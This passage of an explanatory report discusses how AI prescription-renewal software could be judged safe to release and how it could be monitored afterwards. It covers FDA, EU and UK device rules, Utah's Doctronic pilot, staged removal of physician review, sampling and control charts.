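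A fairer contract would make each party responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for the model, the guardrail and the accuracy of the safety case. The practice would answer for staffing and filing hospital letters, and the prescriber for ignoring a danger shown on the screen. A court may divide responsibility differently, so practices need legal advice before they sign. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for organisations that share information about AI safety problems, because fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. Such protection should cover reporting without excusing the original negligence, or injured patients would bear the losses.

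### Four possible verdicts

The reviewers can choose among four verdicts, because a yes-or-no decision would force them to treat a small, containable weakness as either harmless or disqualifying.

| Verdict | When it fits | What it would mean for the renewal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The main claim has survived every serious attack | All the practices use it for its full intended use |
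| Release with conditions | Limits that somebody can enforce would contain the known weaknesses | Some practices use it, with certain drugs excluded |
| More evidence | A feasible study could change the decision, and patients can safely wait | The developer checks hospital records for missed dangers before anyone uses it |
| Refuse | The evidence contradicts the main claim, or no practical limit would make the risk acceptable | The practices keep their current system |

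Conditions need an owner, a deadline and a consequence. An example is "The practice manager suspends the assistant if prescribers catch fewer than 75% of planted renewals in any three months", provided there are enough planted renewals to measure the rate. "Prescribers should remain vigilant" doesn't qualify, because nobody can check it. Anyone who refuses to sign should give the reason in writing, and the next hospital to consider the product should be able to read it.

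Releasing the invented assistant with conditions seems the most reasonable choice. The audit suggests that prescribers working alone let through about 100 unsafe renewals a year. Even if their catch rate fell to 70% when using the assistant, about 30 would get through, so a long delay would probably harm more patients than a careful release. The practices could release it first where hospital letters arrive electronically, send every request from a patient on blood thinners straight to a prescriber, and keep planting test renewals. If the audit had found only 10 unsafe renewals a year, the assistant might make care worse, and the practices should ask for more evidence before releasing it.

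## What regulators ask for

Even if the practices are willing to release the renewal assistant with conditions, the developer may need a regulator's permission to sell it. Regulators usually expect the developer to propose a standard, justify it and show that the product meets it. They rarely specify an acceptable error rate themselves.

### When software counts as a medical device

Under American law, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product and not in another. A company that sells it to diagnose pneumonia needs FDA authorization, but a hospital that uses it to schedule appointments does not.

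Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Congressional Research Service lists exclusions for administrative software, general wellness products, electronic patient records and software that stores or displays certain data. The Act also excludes some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional choose a diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

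- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, one factor the agency considers is whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. The new guidance is looser than the 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

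The renewal assistant might therefore escape FDA review, because it reads text, advises a prescriber, and could show the kidney result and the guideline behind each proposal. But the exclusion depends on whether prescribers can check this information, not whether they do, so it could still apply when a prescriber approves 40 renewals in two minutes without reading it.

Many other products fall outside review too. In MedTech Dive, Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, describes most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The glucose-sensor company Dexcom, for example, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that makes wellness recommendations, and says it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA. General-purpose chatbots are also currently outside the agency's authority, although the medical ethicist Kellie Owens considers them one of the more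 dangerous uses of generative AI for health. If the renewal assistant is exempt, the practices can't assume anyone has checked its safety case, so they should ask to see it.

### Three routes to the American market

If the assistant is a device, the developer's route to market depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker has to show |
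|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | The rules for all devices, plus any special rules for this type, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective, normally from clinical studies |

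More than 96% of AI devices take the first route, according to an American Hospital Association figure reported in the trade magazine 24x7.

To be substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate, a new device must have the same intended use. It must also use the same technology, or differ only in ways that don't raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the maker needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating trials for a product that closely resembles a well-understood one.

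But equivalence doesn't show that patients do better with the device, or that the predicate was good. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. If each of five successive devices missed one more emergency in 100 than its predicate, and the FDA accepted each difference as too small to matter, the miss rate could rise from 10% to 15%.

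Equivalence is also harder to establish for language models, because two models can give the same answers on a test but different answers to untested requests. UpDoc's maker could cite an older insulin calculator as a predicate, but the renewal assistant may not have a suitable one. Its developer would probably need the De Novo route, which IDx-DR took in 2018. A device authorized through De Novo can then serve as a predicate, so a lenient decision on the first prescription-renewal assistant could lower the standard for later ones.

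"Reasonable assurance" has no fixed numerical threshold, but the FDA sometimes sets one for a particular type of device. In 2018 it created a category for continuous glucose monitors that can feed readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. When such a monitor reads below 70 mg/dL, the reading must be within 15 mg/dL of the true blood value more than 85% of the time, and the maker must show this with 95% confidence. Such a rule is practical because each reading has a right answer and a trial can collect thousands of readings. No such figure exists for prescription renewals, so the developer would have to defend its own pass mark of 0.05%.

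### The status of the 2026 discussion paper

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks 26 questions, including some about its risk grid, ten test elements and five approaches to clinical confirmation. The paper isn't binding. The FDA states that it isn't draft or final guidance and doesn't describe the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October.

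*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, but that could take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency's policy emerged from decisions on individual products.

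The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the risk grid to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but not to assign a device's class or route to market. The Chamber fears that small differences in how makers describe their products could lead to very different obligations, so companies would design around the grid's boundaries instead of the risks. It also asks for worked examples, because the line between informing a user and directing an action isn't obvious. That seems fair, given how hard the renewal assistant is to place.

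Hospitals and doctors were more concerned about who is responsible for failures. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is true of the model and the guardrail, but the renewal assistant's developer can't learn that a patient was admitted with a bleed unless a practice or hospital reports it, so providers need some duties too.

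### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring says this monitoring could include repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and checking for drift.

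Innolitics argues for moving some of the burden of testing from before launch to after it. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the product and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics argues that serious manufacturers will monitor their products anyway, so the change could save money and give the FDA more evidence. The consultancy has a commercial interest, since it helps companies get such devices cleared. But it is right that a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, which is a particular problem for a product whose foundation model may change several times a year.

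MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts companies from needing authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant is Limbic, whose AI therapist talks to patients by phone.

Checking more of a system's outputs after release reveals unsafe ones much sooner. Suppose the renewal assistant's developer tests only 1,500 renewals before release and finds none unsafe. The true rate could still be 0.2%, four times the pass mark. At that rate, graders who check every renewal in use will find the first unsafe one after about 500 on average. If they check one in ten, it will take about 5,000 renewals, and about ten unsafe ones will have reached patients by then.

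Whether those ten justify refusing the trade depends on how good current care is. In the invented audit, prescribers working alone did no better, but if their rate were only 0.02%, nine of the ten would be additional. A regulator can't tell which case applies without knowing how good current care is.

Critics have reason to doubt that the monitoring would happen as promised. Before authorisation, a company has to produce evidence to sell its product. Afterwards it has less reason to look for problems, and a regulator that intervenes has to act against a product that clinics have come to rely on. Owens welcomes the FDA's attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should keep their products working well, which she says is "not always happening".

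The parties also disagree about who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive found that in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing frameworks instead of adding requirements. Companies should not get both a lighter review and no new monitoring duties, because patients would lose protection.

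Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for testing before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, while those for control after sale may need new powers. The agency could therefore end up relaxing its demands before it can enforce the monitoring that was supposed to replace them. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device lobby AdvaMed argues the FDA's powers are already sufficient. Congress seems less sure, and has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new authority to oversee AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

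Lenz writes that earlier FDA guidance already allows data gathered while a device is in use to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

The trade could work if the permission expired automatically, because the developer would still need good evidence to stay on the market. For example, the FDA might authorise the renewal assistant for 12 months in a limited number of practices, and the authorisation would lapse unless the developer supplied a set number of independently checked renewals. This would still be a poor arrangement for a product whose likely failures are rare and fatal, because a year of monitoring might not reveal one.

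### Changes approved in advance

Medical device law is designed for products that stay largely the same after authorisation. A maker that wants to change a product significantly normally has to apply again. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain changes in advance, so the maker can carry them out without a new application. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress gave them a firm legal basis in 2022.

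FDA guidance from August 2025 recommends that a plan for an AI device describe each intended change, explain how the maker will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. Crowell & Moring point out that the maker has to submit the plan with the original application, so it needs to start on the plan while designing the product.

For the renewal assistant, one entry might allow new drug pairs in the fixed rules if each rule blocks every brand name and code for both drugs. Another might allow a new foundation model if the whole assistant passes a fresh test of 8,190 renewals, with prescribers using the real screen. The FDA would find the second change harder to approve in advance, because nobody can describe the weaknesses of a model that doesn't exist yet. Letting the assistant change doses would alter its intended use, so it would need a new application.

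A plan also covers only changes that the maker expects. A supplier might update the foundation model without notice, so Innolitics advises makers to negotiate contracts that fix the model's version and require warning of changes. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a test every night, which should reveal a change of model quickly, but not a change in the patients if the test cases stay the same. Lenz identifies a related gap in the FDA's quality rules. They require new checks when a maker changes the design, but a generative AI device's performance can drift without a design change.

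Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering several levels of control over changes, from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. The level should depend on what the change could do to patients rather than on its size. For example, replacing a model can affect every renewal even though it takes only one line of code. A complete redesign of the log-in page may not affect any renewals.

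### A confidential file on the foundation model

The renewal assistant's developer can't describe how its supplier trained the model if the supplier keeps that secret. The FDA has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" for this problem. The supplier would give the agency information in confidence and could let device makers refer to it in their applications. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares it to a system for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to share its recipe with a drug maker, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

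Innolitics lists what the FDA would like in a file: the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, test results for different patient groups, guardrails, commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

The notice of updates may be the most useful item, because a developer can act on it. Other items might help only the FDA. If the file recorded that the model often confuses two drug names, but the supplier kept this confidential, the renewal assistant's developer couldn't write a rule to catch the mistake. A good scheme would require suppliers to share known medical failures with the device maker too. Suppliers have little reason to take part, as the FDA recognises. A company whose model serves hundreds of millions of people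 may not care much about a few medical customers, unless those customers start choosing suppliers that have filed.

### Licensing AI as doctors are licensed

Some researchers want to go further and have clinical AI overseen much as clinicians are. Innolitics names three publications that the FDA's paper cites: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Lenz describes the FDA's version as modelled on medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

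Under such a system, the renewal assistant might first have to pass an exam on drug interactions and emergencies. A prescriber would then check every proposal it made. If it did well, it could be allowed to renew low-risk drugs alone, but it would have to requalify every year and whenever its model was replaced. It could lose some or all of its licence after a serious error.

The approach is attractive because medicine already has a way to judge doctors without testing them on every case. Examiners sample a doctor's knowledge, and supervisors watch her work and gradually give her more independence. Innolitics also likes the idea of a common exam, because reviewers could compare products directly instead of reading a different test from every company.

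But exam results are weaker evidence of a language model's ability than of a doctor's. A doctor who can diagnose a rare disease will nearly always notice that a 7 kg patient isn't an adult, whereas a model may diagnose the disease and miss the error in the patient's record. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, chatbots that did well on written scenarios gave little help to the people who used them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants makers to show performance on specific tasks, and objects to broad claims of "competency" that imply human-like ability.

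A licence like a doctor's does not suit an AI system, which can repeat the same mistake in thousands of places at once. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, and the licence would then apply to a model no longer in use. The threat of losing a licence makes a doctor careful but does not affect software, so any penalty has to fall on the company.

The FDA also faces a legal obstacle, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine and American states license clinicians. RAPS reports that this led some of the agency's advisers at a 2024 meeting to question whether it should get involved with generative AI devices at all. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes similar doubts among lawyers about devices that can do a doctor's work. States can act without the FDA, as Utah did when it waived some of its rules for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

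The FDA says it would adapt the idea of licensing software like a doctor to device law, so its proposal is a way of testing devices rather than a true licence. Lenz notes that the proposed exams and supervised practice are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and wonders whether the new names will help. The most useful parts of the analogy are granting independence gradually and retesting regularly, and a regulator could require both without treating the software as a doctor.

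### The European Union

The EU has two sets of rules for medical AI. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since 2021. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a patient's health to deteriorate seriously or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation designated by a government, called a notified body, has to assess the maker's evidence. The renewal assistant could well fall into one of the top two classes because of naproxen and warfarin. In the United States, the same product might not count as a medical device.

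The regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. They must also "specify and justify the level of clinical evidence" they rely on. The regulation sets no general limit on error rates.

For AI devices that a notified body must assess, the AI Act of 2024 adds further duties. Makers must test the devices against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose, and state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Makers must therefore set a numerical pass mark before testing, but they can choose the number themselves. A weak threshold could satisfy the Act's wording unless the notified body challenges it.

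As passed, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that to 2 August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and regulate them mainly under device law.

European law is stricter on foundation models than the FDA's master file proposal. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to the businesses that build on them. The device maker receives this documentation, not just a regulator, so the renewal assistant's developer could use it in the hazard log. The AI Act also has an equivalent of the American change plan. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its maker specified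 in the original one.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still relies on regulations from 2002, which follow older EU law and put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers of products in this class declare their own compliance, and no outside body reviews the evidence before sale. The renewal assistant would probably be in this class, although practices in England would still need the clinical safety documents that NHS standards require.

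The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, plans to move more software into higher risk classes. It has already tightened the rules for products in use, and since June 2025 makers have had to collect safety data more actively and report serious incidents sooner. Low-class software in Britain therefore gets little scrutiny before sale and more afterwards. This is close to the trade the FDA is considering, although nobody designed the British system as one.

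The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work out together how to test difficult products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare and asked it to recommend a new framework during 2026. Any new framework will have to keep or replace the current approach to acceptable risk. British device law, like the EU's, requires makers to show that the risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients, and sets no numerical limit. A developer who brought the 0.05% pass mark to the MHRA would have to explain where it came from, starting with why one serious injury in four years is tolerable.

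## Release in stages, monitor and withdraw if necessary

At 50,000 renewals a year, the renewal assistant would handle more requests in its first nine weeks of use than the 8,190 in its final test. Some faults will appear only in use. A staged release limits how many patients those faults can affect. It starts with few patients and close human checking, and relaxes the checks only as evidence comes in.

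The Epic Sepsis Model spread through American hospitals without such stages. This warning tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the Michigan study by Wong, Otles and colleagues. Epic offered it as part of its record-keeping software, which many American hospitals use, and hundreds of hospitals had the model by the time the study came out in 2021. Epic's own tests suggested that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis as higher risk at least 76% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, and only about one in eight hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. A hospital could learn how many cases the model missed only by counting the patients who developed sepsis without an alert.

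Michigan's hospital had already turned off the alerts in April 2020, when Covid changed the mix of patients with fevers and false alerts increased. It could act quickly because clinicians noticed the problem and a committee had the authority to withdraw the tool.

### The terms of Utah's pilot

Utah has tried a more cautious approach with a real product that resembles the invented assistant. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions and is meant to do so without a doctor. State law reserves that task for licensed professionals, but Utah's AI office can waive rules for a trial. The office and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. The service opened in January 2026.

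The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of about 190 drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. The list includes naproxen and two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the danger in the invented example exists here too.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or its label. The system then looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks her about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. It must send the request to a doctor if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case falls outside clinical guidelines. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can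 refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Surescripts is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on one practice's records, so it could show a blood thinner prescribed by another doctor even if the hospital's letter never arrived.

Doctors' checks decrease over three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
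| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, and the whole system once a year |

Published accounts disagree about these numbers. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two will sample 10% of cases. But Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B counts patients, regardless of which drugs they take, and requires a review of every decision in phase two. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which discusses a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also counts 250 patients.

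Requiring 250 renewals in each of the nine or more drug classes on Doctronic's list would mean at least 2,250 reviews before full automation. Under the actual terms, the first 250 patients might include only a few who take dangerous drugs such as blood thinners, and phase two would still begin for everyone.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of renewals accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with the AI, users' complaints and a random selection of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". That requirement is weak because a patient with a bleed will go to a hospital, where the doctors may not know that an AI renewed her tablets and so may not tell Doctronic.

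Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement sets no error rate at which the state should stop the pilot. It names benchmarks for each phase, such as "physician concordance rate", but gives no pass marks for them. A second pilot, run by a company called Legion, does have pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

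### What the first five months showed

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals |
| AI escalated the request | 28% of requests |
| Physician judged the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations |

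These figures are encouraging for a new system, but Fierce Healthcare points out that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a danger that the AI hadn't asked about.

The 97% is higher than the 91% because the company had a second physician review only the renewals that the first had not approved, which could raise the score but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another, but the published figures can't establish that without second opinions on the approved cases.

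Neither figure is a safety rate, because many of the renewals that physicians held back may have been harmless. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that these physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the disagreements reported by then from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, both figures are below the 98% that Legion has to exceed.

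Physicians considered the other 31% of escalations, about 9% of all requests, too cautious. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office, quoted by TechTarget, is rightly in no hurry to see that happen. A change that clears more safe requests may also clear more unsafe ones, and agreement rates measured before the change wouldn't show this.

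The office also reported, about three months after launch, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. If there were no reported incidents in 250 cases, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 1.2% on the incident rate, or about 600 serious incidents a year for a service with 50,000 annual renewals. Another 1,000 cases without an incident would lower the limit to 0.24%, or 120 a year. In phase one, a physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy gets it, so these limits would apply to the AI and the physician together.

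### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and they argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, recalled officials in effect telling members that the pilot was under way and that they had no say in it.

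The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board that the board's role is advisory.

The reply defends phase one well but doesn't answer the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians put that objection more precisely when it opposed renewals "without contemporaneous physician review". Public Citizen, a consumer group, similarly warns that human review in such pilots becomes episodic. The board was also right that it should have seen the plan earlier, as the state's next move showed.

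On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed several changes, some in response to public comments from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, planned operations and newly started painkillers such as naproxen, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also need a physician's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Outside experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and had some risky drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on it. The office's memo also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which seems inconsistent with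 the new tests.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals.

The office chose a compromise on access to patients' full medical records. Surescripts lists the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a specialist's advice to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot mainly covers. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and requiring full records could exclude many of them. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason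 if they decline. This is defensible while a physician approves every renewal. It would be less defensible once that stops, because a patient who declined both could get a renewal from an AI without access to her medical records or latest test results.

Relations have since improved, and the state and the board have set up a joint working group. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* brings in outside clinicians to review proposals. The state has also started an independent review of Doctronic's data. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but seven months after launch physicians were still approving every refill.

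In October, meanwhile, Utah added three pilots to the programme, covering first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The state brought in outside evaluators with this round (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no doctor has yet decided that the drug suits the patient, so Doctronic's record on renewals provides little support for letting AI issue first prescriptions.

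### Taking the prescriber away is a new release

Phase two ends human review, so nobody checks a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the invented example, all 100 unsafe renewals a year that get past the guardrail would then reach patients. That is a rate of 0.2%, four times the pass mark. Patients would suffer about one serious injury a year instead of one every five years, even though the software was the same. The practices should therefore treat the end of human review as a new release, with its own safety case and signatures.

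The practices might accept the unreviewed assistant on the grounds that its 0.2% rate matches that of prescribers working alone in the invented audit, making it as safe as the old system and much faster. But patients would lose the fivefold improvement they already have, and the practices would first have to change the pass mark openly.

The reviewed stage can supply most of the evidence for this decision, as long as the practices record which renewals prescribers stop. Without review, each unsafe renewal that a prescriber catches would have gone out. If prescribers caught none in 6,000 renewals, the assistant might be ready to work alone, or the prescribers might have stopped reading. Planting unsafe test cases among the renewals would help to show whether prescribers are still reading them.

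Utah's stages would be too short for this purpose. An assistant that made unsafe renewals 0.2% of the time, four times the pass mark, would have a 14% chance of making none in 1,000, and so could finish phase two with a perfect record. Reviewing renewals afterwards protects patients only if it happens quickly. The agreement sets no deadline, though the state told the board that review would come soon after each prescription. A same-day check could let the pharmacist cancel a dangerous renewal before the patient collects it, but by the end of the month most patients would already have taken the medicine.

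The practices could also end review for some drugs before others. They could let the assistant renew vitamin D and skin creams without a prescriber's approval while prescribers kept approving blood thinners for years. Prescribers would stop reviewing renewals for each group of drugs only after they had reviewed enough renewals in that group.

### Random samples and targeted ones

Once nobody checks every renewal, the practices depend on samples. If independent clinicians checked a random 10% of the invented assistant's renewals, they would read 5,000 a year. They would find about ten unsafe renewals if the unsafe rate were 0.2%, and about 2.5 if it were at the pass mark. A year of checks is usually enough to tell these two rates apart, but a month is not, because even at the higher rate the clinicians would find no unsafe renewals in 43% of months. A 5% sample, the minimum in Utah's third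 phase, would halve both the number of renewals checked and the number of unsafe ones they could expect to find.

Targeted review finds more errors for the same work. Suppose 5% of renewals involve a blood thinner, failing kidneys or a recent hospital stay, and these include 60 of the 100 unsafe renewals. Checking all 2,500 would find those 60, while a random sample of the same size would find about five. The practices could also review renewals followed by a hospital admission within a month, which may reveal dangers that weren't in the record at the time.

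But a targeted sample can't show the overall rate, and it contains only the kinds of problems someone expected. The practices need both random and targeted samples, counted separately. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation. This is an inexpensive way to choose cases for clinicians to read, but it can't replace the random sample, because the reviewing model may miss the same dangers as the model it checks.

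### Reading the results over time

A control chart plots a measure weekly or monthly, with limits that chance alone would seldom cross. The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Engineers developed the chart for factories, and hospitals use it to track infections and falls.

The chart works well for common events. If the hypothetical guardrail flags 2% of safe renewals and 90% of unsafe ones, it raises about 36 flags a week, and random variation alone will very rarely push the count below 18 or above 54. If an update doubled the false alarms, the average would rise to 55, and the chart would probably give a warning within a couple of weeks.

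It can miss a much more dangerous change. Suppose the guardrail's catch rate fell from 90% to 50%. Flags would drop only to about 28 a week, well inside the limits, but the unsafe renewals reaching patients would rise from 20 a year to 100, even if prescribers still caught 80% of those they saw. The practices have to test the guardrail regularly with planted cases to notice this.

Unsafe renewals in the random sample are so rare that the limit has to be a small whole number. With 1,250 renewals checked each quarter, the options are as follows.

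| Unsafe renewals in a quarter that trigger an investigation | Chance of a trigger at the pass mark (0.05%) | Chance at four times the pass mark (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 13% | 71% |
| 3 or more | 3% | 46% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% | 24% |

With a limit of three, an assistant with an unsafe renewal rate of 0.2% would take just over six months on average to trigger an investigation, and about 55 unsafe renewals would reach patients by then. A limit of two would shorten this time but trigger a needless investigation about every two years. Checking every renewal for the first quarter avoids this trade-off. With a limit of 13, full checking would detect the 0.2% rate more than 99% of the time, with about a 1% chance of a false trigger. This is a strong reason to check every renewal for a few months after any major change.

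Monitoring the requests often reveals drift earlier than monitoring the errors. The practices can chart the share of patients on blood thinners, the number of hospital letters arriving each day and the average time a prescriber spends on a renewal. None of these measures requires a clinician's judgement, so the charts can be updated every morning. A sudden fall in hospital letters would be a reason to act before any patient has a bleed.

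### What incident reports are good for

Incident reports can't measure the error rate. At the pass mark, the invented assistant would cause one serious injury in four years, and perhaps nobody would connect the injury with the software. If the assistant is safe, the practices should expect no reports in a year, but they would quite often receive none even if it were unsafe.

Reports are better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. A pharmacist may notice that the assistant confuses two inhalers with similar names, an error that no planned test covered. Utah's agreement encourages patients to report problems by requiring Doctronic to tell them that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state.

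A software error should also be handled differently from a doctor's mistake. When a prescriber overlooks a drug interaction, the practice talks to her, but software that overlooks one has probably done so for every similar patient. After a single report that the software missed the interaction between naproxen and rivaroxaban, someone should search the records that day for everyone else taking both.

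### When the supplier updates the model

The developer needs to test the whole assistant again when it adopts a new foundation model. Because the assistant is already in use, the developer can also run the new version silently beside the old one on the same requests. Over six weeks, each version would produce about 5,800 proposals. If they disagreed on 3% of them, clinicians would have about 174 cases to read, which would take a few days. The full test is still necessary because the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

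If the new version passes, it should go to one or two practices first, with full checking, while the old version remains available as a fallback. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so the developer needs to know the retirement date well in advance. Otherwise, it may have to use an untested model or go without one.

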